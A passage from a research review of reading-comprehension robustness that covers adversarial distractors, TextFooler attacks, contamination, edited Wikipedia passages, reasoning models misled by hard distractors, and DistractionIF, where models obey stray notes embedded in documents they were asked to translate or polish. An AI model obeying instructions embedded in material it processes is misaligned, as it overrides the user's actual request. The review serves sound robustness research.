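The result depends on the task. In sentiment analysis, both larger models and more pretraining text improved average robustness. But when models trained on single sentences had to classify whole film reviews, larger ones did worse than smaller ones with the same in-distribution score. Trends found in question answering may therefore not apply to other language tasks, or vice versa.

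Liu and colleagues tested prompt fine-tuning only on the other two tasks. It improved average robustness when training data was scarce, but the advantage disappeared with about 130 examples for sentiment analysis and about 1,000 for comparing sentences. This agrees with the decline Awadalla and colleagues found between 16 and 1,024 examples. Zero-shot models were no more robust than models with a little prompt fine-tuning, so using no training data at all may not improve robustness further.

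### Architecture, data and adaptation

The dispute over adversarial accuracy is usually about whether researchers should improve the architecture or the training data. On natural shifts, the evidence suggests that architecture matters little among models with the same in-distribution accuracy. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that the architectures had learned from different collections of general text, which weakens their comparison. A more robust architecture could have learned from less suitable text, which would have hidden its advantage.

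That seems unlikely across so many models. If either factor had a large effect, some families should have stood clearly above or below the line. The overlap is reasonable evidence that neither mattered much within the range tested, although it can't rule out a small effect. Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment helps because it changes the amount of pretraining text while keeping the architecture the same.

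Architecture and pretraining can still greatly improve a system without moving it off the trend line. XLNet systems beat the BERT-Large baseline by 7 to 9 points on the competition's unfamiliar datasets. XLNet uses a different training method from BERT and was trained on much more text, so it is unclear which difference produced the gain.

The evidence for better question-answering data is also mixed. Delphi and BERT-cased-whole-word support it, but the other BERT system in the table followed the trend despite training on the same six datasets. How Longpre and colleagues used the data, especially the segments without answers, may have mattered as much as the variety of its sources.

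Adaptation is a third factor, alongside architecture and data. The same pretrained GPT model can be on or above the trend depending on how many SQuAD examples it trains on. The number of examples is a property of the data, but training on more of them moves the model down toward the trend, when more data might be expected to help. Adding a new output layer for training is a separate choice that changes neither the pretrained network nor the examples.

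### Whether the findings hold under attack

The finding on architecture may not extend to distractors. In Miller and colleagues' results, one version of Reinforced Mnemonic Reader and one version of BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo have almost the same exact-match scores on SQuAD, 81.4 and 81.0. The BiDAF system leads by 57.1 to 54.8 on Amazon reviews, but Reinforced Mnemonic Reader leads by 59.5 to 38.7 under AddSent. These older systems differ in more than architecture, but their scores show that two systems can respond similarly to a natural shift and very differently to distractors.

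The evidence on size is less clear. In the same collection, a base and a large BERT from one team tie on SQuAD at about 84 EM. The large version scores 4.8 points higher under AddSent, but it also scores 4.3 points higher on Amazon reviews. This pair departs from the average pattern on both tests, so it is not evidence that size matters specifically for distractors.

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) later tested adaptation against a different kind of attack in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*. They trained RoBERTa on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ in two ways. In the standard version, a new layer converts the network's output into an answer. In the prompt version, the network fills in a missing word, as it did in pretraining, and certain words count as "yes" and others as "no". They then attacked the models with TextFooler, which searches among words with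 similar meanings for replacements that cause wrong answers, and with a second method that misspells words.

| Training method | Unaltered text | TextFooler | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layer | 80.6% | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| New layer, with FreeLB++ | 80.6% | 37.2% | 46.6% |
| Prompt | 82.0% | 42.9% | 51.6% |
| Prompt, with adversarial training | 81.1% | 52.2% | 59.7% |

The prompt version scored 14.7 points higher than the standard version under TextFooler, but only 1.4 points higher on unaltered text. Further experiments traced the difference to pretraining and the random starting values of the standard version's new layer. Without pretraining, the two versions were about equally robust. Adding new random parameters to the prompt version made it much less robust, while removing some from the standard version made it more robust.

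Prompts helped less with natural shifts, adding about 2 points across five sentiment tests from unfamiliar sources, compared with an average of 8 points under attack across three tasks. FreeLB++ also improved accuracy under TextFooler, while the related FreeLB had no visible effect in Awadalla and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different tasks and versions of the method, but their results are consistent with earlier evidence from images that robustness to one kind of change need not extend to another.

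Some of the altered BoolQ examples may have been unfair. When Raman and colleagues tested human readers across the attacks, people were 11% less accurate on altered text than on the originals, and some of the changes made a different answer correct. The search also targeted each model separately, so the models were tested on different examples.

Even a fair version of this test would measure something different from AddSent, because TextFooler exploits oversensitivity and AddSent mainly exploits overstability. Prompts could therefore help against TextFooler without helping against AddSent. None of these studies tested this directly by adapting one pretrained model in each of these ways and running AddOneSent on every version.

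## Large language models given distracting text, 2023 to 2026

No one seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on both SQuAD and either AddSent or AdversarialQA, a set of questions people wrote to defeat a model. The latest such comparison dates from 2024. Newer models tested on other kinds of distracting text still lose accuracy, in some cases more than half of it.

### What a model has already seen

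For a system trained only on SQuAD, more SQuAD questions are the obvious in-distribution test. A large language model learns from a large collection of web text and then from examples of many tasks. SQuAD is at most a small part of that training, which may also include its adversarial versions. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are outside the models' training distribution. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, warn that nobody knows which public datasets are new to these models. The only distribution shift they consider certain is a shift in time, which requires test data newer than the model's training data.

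Researchers call the leak of test questions into training data contamination. It can make the gap between two tests look smaller or larger. Suppose that a model has memorized a share *m* of the answers and gives them whatever the passage contains. On the remaining questions, it scores *s* on the ordinary test and *a* on the adversarial one. AddSent reuses SQuAD's questions, so the memorized answers help on both tests and the gap becomes

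$$\big[m+(1-m)s\big]-\big[m+(1-m)a\big]=(1-m)(s-a)$$

AdversarialQA has new questions about SQuAD's passages. If the model has memorized only the SQuAD answers, the gap is

$$\big[m+(1-m)s\big]-a=(s-a)+m(1-s)$$

With *s* = 0.9, *a* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.3, a true gap of 30 points appears as 21 points on AddSent and 33 on AdversarialQA.

Developers can search their own training text for leaked test examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a test example shares with the training text. An example counts as contaminated if enough of its tokens belong to such runs. The developers then compared scores on the whole test with scores on the clean part. They estimated that contamination had raised scores on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions by 4 to 5 points. On SQuAD, many examples counted as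 contaminated even at a low threshold, but the models scored no higher on the whole test than on the clean part. Either the overlap didn't help or the method was too crude to detect the benefit. A match with text from a Wikipedia passage also doesn't show that the model saw the question and its answer.

Another way to look for leaks is to rewrite the questions. *ThinkBench* (2025) reports that rewriting lowered most models' accuracy much less on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition than on a larger set, and takes this as evidence that problems from before 2024 had leaked. But sensitivity to wording can also cause a large drop, whether or not a model has seen the original problems.

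### SQuAD and AdversarialQA in 2023

Yuan and colleagues varied the size of T5 models, the number of training steps, the number of SQuAD examples and the share of parameters they trained. They then plotted each model's SQuAD score against its scores on other datasets.

Yuan and colleagues plotted models' in-distribution scores against their scores on other datasets and found three common patterns across several language tasks. In most cases the points followed one straight line, and in some the score on the other dataset fell before it rose. With SQuAD and AdversarialQA, the points followed two joined straight lines, as AdversarialQA scores rose slowly with SQuAD scores at first, then much faster once the models were good at SQuAD. They suggest that a model first learns shortcuts that work only on SQuAD and picks up more general skills later. Experiments by Lai and colleagues support this,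 as models learned shortcut questions faster.

The bend could also come partly from the percentage scale. Their fully trained T5 scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 51.2 on AdversarialQA. If every model's score fell by the same amount as this T5's on the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, SQuAD scores of 50, 70 and 90 would correspond to AdversarialQA scores of about 7, 18 and 43. Going from 50 to 70 on SQuAD would then come with a gain of 11 points on AdversarialQA, and going from 70 to 90 with a gain of 25, without any change in how the models learn.

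The researchers also tested large language models with no examples (zero-shot) or with a few SQuAD examples in the input (in-context).

| Model | Use of SQuAD examples | SQuAD F1 | AdversarialQA F1 | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Full training set | 93.1 | 51.2 | 42 | 45% |
| T5-3B | Full training set | 94.4 | 57.5 | 37 | 39% |
| text-davinci-003 | None | 83.7 | 55.5 | 28 | 34% |
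| text-davinci-003 | In-context | 82.3 | 57.6 | 25 | 30% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | In-context | 82.8 | 50.8 | 32 | 39% |
| LLaMA-7B | In-context | 67.6 | 37.4 | 30 | 45% |

T5-3B leads text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, by 12 points on SQuAD, but the two are level on AdversarialQA. Awadalla and colleagues found a similar pattern under natural shifts, where a fully fine-tuned model's 10-point lead disappeared on other datasets. Part of the SQuAD lead may come from how the models word their answers. A correct answer loses F1 points if it is longer than the reference answer, and only the T5 models had trained on thousands of SQuAD's short answers.

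All the models scored well below people, who got between 74 and 79 on the three parts of AdversarialQA. text-davinci-003 scored only 0.3 points higher when the examples came from AdversarialQA itself, so unfamiliarity with the kind of question explains little of its shortfall. T5 scored between 50.6 and 51.1 on AdversarialQA with each of three training methods meant to improve robustness, slightly below its score with ordinary training.

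### The last comparison with AddSent

The Llama 3 report is the most recent source to compare a large language model's SQuAD score with its score on Jia and Liang's distractors. It also includes questions from Dynabench, a website where people try to write questions that models get wrong. The developers tested models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They describe the adversarial scores as "substantially lower" both before and after this training, but they plot the scores without giving exact numbers.

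Before assistant training, the smallest model in the report scored 77.0 on SQuAD and the other two each scored 81.8. These scores may not be directly comparable with the AddSent scores. The report's list of standard tests includes version 2 of SQuAD, which has unanswerable questions, while its adversarial comparison cites the original version. The results are evidence that a gap remained in 2024, but they can't show whether it was smaller than BERT's.

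The same models showed no such gap on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. PAWS pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, so a system that only counted shared words would do badly. By 2024, large models could often tell that two similar sentences had different meanings when asked to compare them, but they still had trouble when a similar sentence appeared alongside the true evidence in a passage.

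### Passages that Wikipedia editors changed

Wikipedia's editors have revised the Wikipedia passages used in SQuAD since 2016. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used these revisions as a natural test, replacing a passage with its next version and keeping only the questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text.

Most edits lowered performance only slightly. Sixteen BERT-type models lost at most 1% of their F1 on the original SQuAD and about 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The researchers then collected 234 questions that such models had failed after an edit and tested newer models on those questions. A response counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

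| Model | Original passages | Edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 82.1 | 68.4 |

Some of this loss is probably due to faulty questions. When human annotators checked 210 similar failures, they judged that a reader could still find the right answer in 86% of them. If the remaining 14% is a typical rate, faulty questions could account for all of GPT-4o's 7.3-point drop and much of the other models' drops.

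The edits also test something different from AddSent distractors, which leave the evidence unchanged and add text that competes with it. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of the sampled failures, compared with 71.5% of the successes. Models mostly failed when an editor had reworded the evidence, which suggests that they are oversensitive to wording.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on AdversarialQA with thirteen open models, which lost an average of 11% to 13% of their accuracy on the dataset's three parts. They did not report a human check for these questions, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from edits that made the stated answer wrong.

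### Reasoning models given a distractor

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could help them notice that a sentence is about the wrong person. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on eleven datasets covering question answering, reasoning, alignment and software tool use. They presented each question in four settings: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard distractor that a language model had written for it. After removing distractors that might help, they had 2,766 examples in each setting.

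Two of the datasets, MuSiQue and MultihopRAG, are close to reading comprehension. Their questions require evidence from several documents.

| Model | MuSiQue, alone | Random document | Hard distractor | MultihopRAG, alone | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
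| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B version | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 26.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest ordinary score on both datasets, but a hard distractor lowers each score by about 50 points. That is a larger drop than AddSent caused for the average 2017 system, though the questions and distractors are different. DeepSeek-R1 loses only 13 points on MuSiQue and, with the distractor, scores 30 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

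On MuSiQue, ordinary scores predict scores with hard distractors about as well as they did on the SQuAD leaderboard. Pearson's *r* across the seven models is about 0.77, and the same three models score lowest with and without distractors. Adding distractors moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and DeepSeek-R1 from fourth to first. On MultihopRAG, *r* is about zero, although ordinary scores range from 65 to 84. With only seven models, these correlations are very imprecise, but the results give no sign that ordinary scores predict scores with distractors better than they did in 2017.

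Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80% across all eleven datasets, but much of that figure comes from the way they average. They use the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores *x<sub>i</sub>* is

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/x_i}$$

A single score near zero sharply lowers the harmonic mean. The 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on a test of retail customer service, and its harmonic mean fell 81%, from 32.4 to 6.3. Its ordinary average fell 45%, from about 48 to 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean fell 38%, and its ordinary average fell 29%.

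The researchers also argue that random text can undermine a model's alignment, meaning its training to behave as its developers intend. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, but in their table 60.5 is the score with hard distractors. The model scored 90.0 with a random document and 84.0 with a random chat history.

When Lee and colleagues grouped distractors by their similarity to the question, accuracy fell as similarity rose, as it had in 2017, and reasoning grew longer. The groups mixed random text with distractors written for the question, so similarity may not be the only difference between them. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the models weren't writing more simply because they had more to read. The extra reasoning seems to have given the distractor more chances to influence the answer. Giving the models tools such as search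 and a calculator helped when there were no distractors but made results worse when there were.

Systems that search for documents before answering face distractors in ordinary use, because searches often return passages that are on topic but misleading. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when it was given a conflicting passage and to 24.6% when it was given an adversarial one. These percentages match 20, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 57, so the test was probably very small. Accuracy also fell on the other datasets, which makes the direction of the effect more reliable than its size.

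### Stray instructions and larger models

Instructions inside a passage can also distract a model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test in which a user asks for a task such as translating or polishing a document. The document contains three leftover notes, such as "revise this paragraph" or "Output as JSON", that a person would recognize as part of the material. The model has to do the task without obeying the notes.

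Larger models in the Qwen3 family did worse. With reasoning turned off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. The decline appeared whether the instruction came before the document, after it or in the system prompt. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models look for structure in the document and mistake a note for a request, while smaller ones process everything as plain text.

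The strict marking makes the decline look steeper. A response passes only if it meets five conditions: it does the task, ignores each of the three notes and keeps the right format. If failures on the five were independent, a pass rate of 66.0% would correspond to meeting each condition about 92% of the time, and 37.6% to about 82%. Larger models would still do worse, but by about 10 points on each condition rather than the 28 points in the overall pass rate.

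These distractors are instructions rather than false answers, so the result doesn't show that larger models are more likely to answer that Tesla moved to Chicago. A model that follows instructions better may well be more likely to follow the wrong one, which has little to do with checking names and dates. Other findings on model size are mixed. *ThinkBench* reports that larger models are more robust to rewritten questions, while Wu and colleagues found no consistent advantage on edited passages. On MuSiQue with a hard distractor, Qwen3-30B scored 6 points higher than Qwen3-4B, slightly more than its lead without the distractor.

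### Easy questions asked sixteen times

The most recent evidence on the leading models is about how consistently they answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times.

The strictest score requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. If the model gets question *j* right *c<sub>j</sub>* times out of six, the chance that sixteen tries drawn from these answers are all correct is

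$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}$$

One mistake in the 24 answers cuts a group's score from 1 to 1/3. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-try score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the sixteen-try score.

This is a harsher version of AddSent's worst-of-several scoring. The imaginary reader who makes a careless mistake 5% of the time would get all sixteen right in only 44% of the groups. If their mistakes were independent, the five best models would have done so in about 60% of the groups. They did much better because they tend to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall across all the models to questions that a model missed on all six tries, and the rest to questions it sometimes got right.

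Failing one question was a poor predictor of whether a model would fail the others in its group. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. But small changes of wording or layout can make a question harder for many models at once. Different models often failed the same question, and in one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Jia and Liang similarly found that a distractor chosen against one system lowered other systems' accuracy more than a random one did.

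People do not have the clear advantage on this test that they had with SQuAD's distractors. Working without tools, they answered 90.8% of the original questions (one per group) correctly, less than the five best models scored on all four versions. That figure may be slightly high because the researchers kept only groups whose original question at least three of four people had solved. Nobody measured how people would do over sixteen tries.

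Most of the remaining weakness is in vision. A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to errors in reading an image. On the sixteen-try measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only groups and between 64% and 89% on groups with images. The test has no passages with distractors, so it doesn't measure how these models would do on AddSent. But in about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a well-known puzzle without noticing a changed detail, which is the same kind of mistake as overlooking that Tesla had become Tadakatsu.

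The scores also don't measure how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those models directly, though they may share weaknesses with the panel.

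### Whether to change the data, the training or the architecture

Lee and colleagues compared remedies on three open models. They built a training set of questions with and without distractors, some with hints, and used it for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning and answer, and a second model rewards it if the answer is correct. Another version of the reinforcement learning also rewards the model for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful part of the input before it answers. The table gives the harmonic mean over all eleven datasets with hard distractors.

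| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B version | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Better instructions in the prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reward for finding evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, while reinforcement learning on the same data made them better. Because the questions and distractors were the same, this is good evidence that the training method matters. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns to imitate the new answers. In the earlier SQuAD experiments, by contrast, ordinary training on varied distractors raised AddSent scores by more than 30 points, although the distractors were of a familiar kind.

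The benefit for reading was uneven. With the additional reward, the DeepSeek model rose from 8.1 to 30.3 on MuSiQue with hard distractors, but Qwen3-4B rose only from 17.5 to 20.5 and Qwen3-30B from 46.5 to 51.9. The largest improvement that Lee and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B seems to be a mistake. They report that its average with random documents rose 55%, from 35.7 to 55.5, but its eleven scores have a harmonic mean of about 44.7, which would make the improvement 25%.

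Rewarding the model for finding evidence addresses the problem that encouraged shortcuts in SQuAD. When only the final answer counts, a lucky guess or a remembered fact is rewarded as much as careful reading. Min and colleagues' 2018 sentence selector used a similar idea, but it was a separate network that chose the text in advance. The newer method changes the reward while keeping the same architecture.

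Reinforcement learning also helped with stray instructions. Su and colleagues rewarded models for doing the task and ignoring these instructions, which improved robustness by up to 15.5% without harming their general ability to follow instructions. However, both teams made their training and test distractors in much the same way. Although Lee and colleagues used different source material and checked for overlap, neither result shows how well the training would work against a new kind of distractor.

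Training on altered passages can still help smaller models. When Wu and colleagues added edited Wikipedia passages to SQuAD's training set, the BERT-type model DeBERTa improved from 78.5 to 81.5 F1 on their difficult edited passages and lost less than a point on the original ones. Training on artificial changes, such as altered characters or words, sometimes helped more than training on real edits. Wu and colleagues did not try either method on large language models.

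There is less evidence on architecture. In Su and colleagues' tests, turning on reasoning made the smaller Qwen3 models, up to about 32 billion parameters, more likely to obey stray notes. It made three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, less likely to obey them. One of these has 30 billion parameters, so total size can't fully explain the difference. But the models may also have differed in training, and the test measures obedience to notes, not the ability to reject a false answer.
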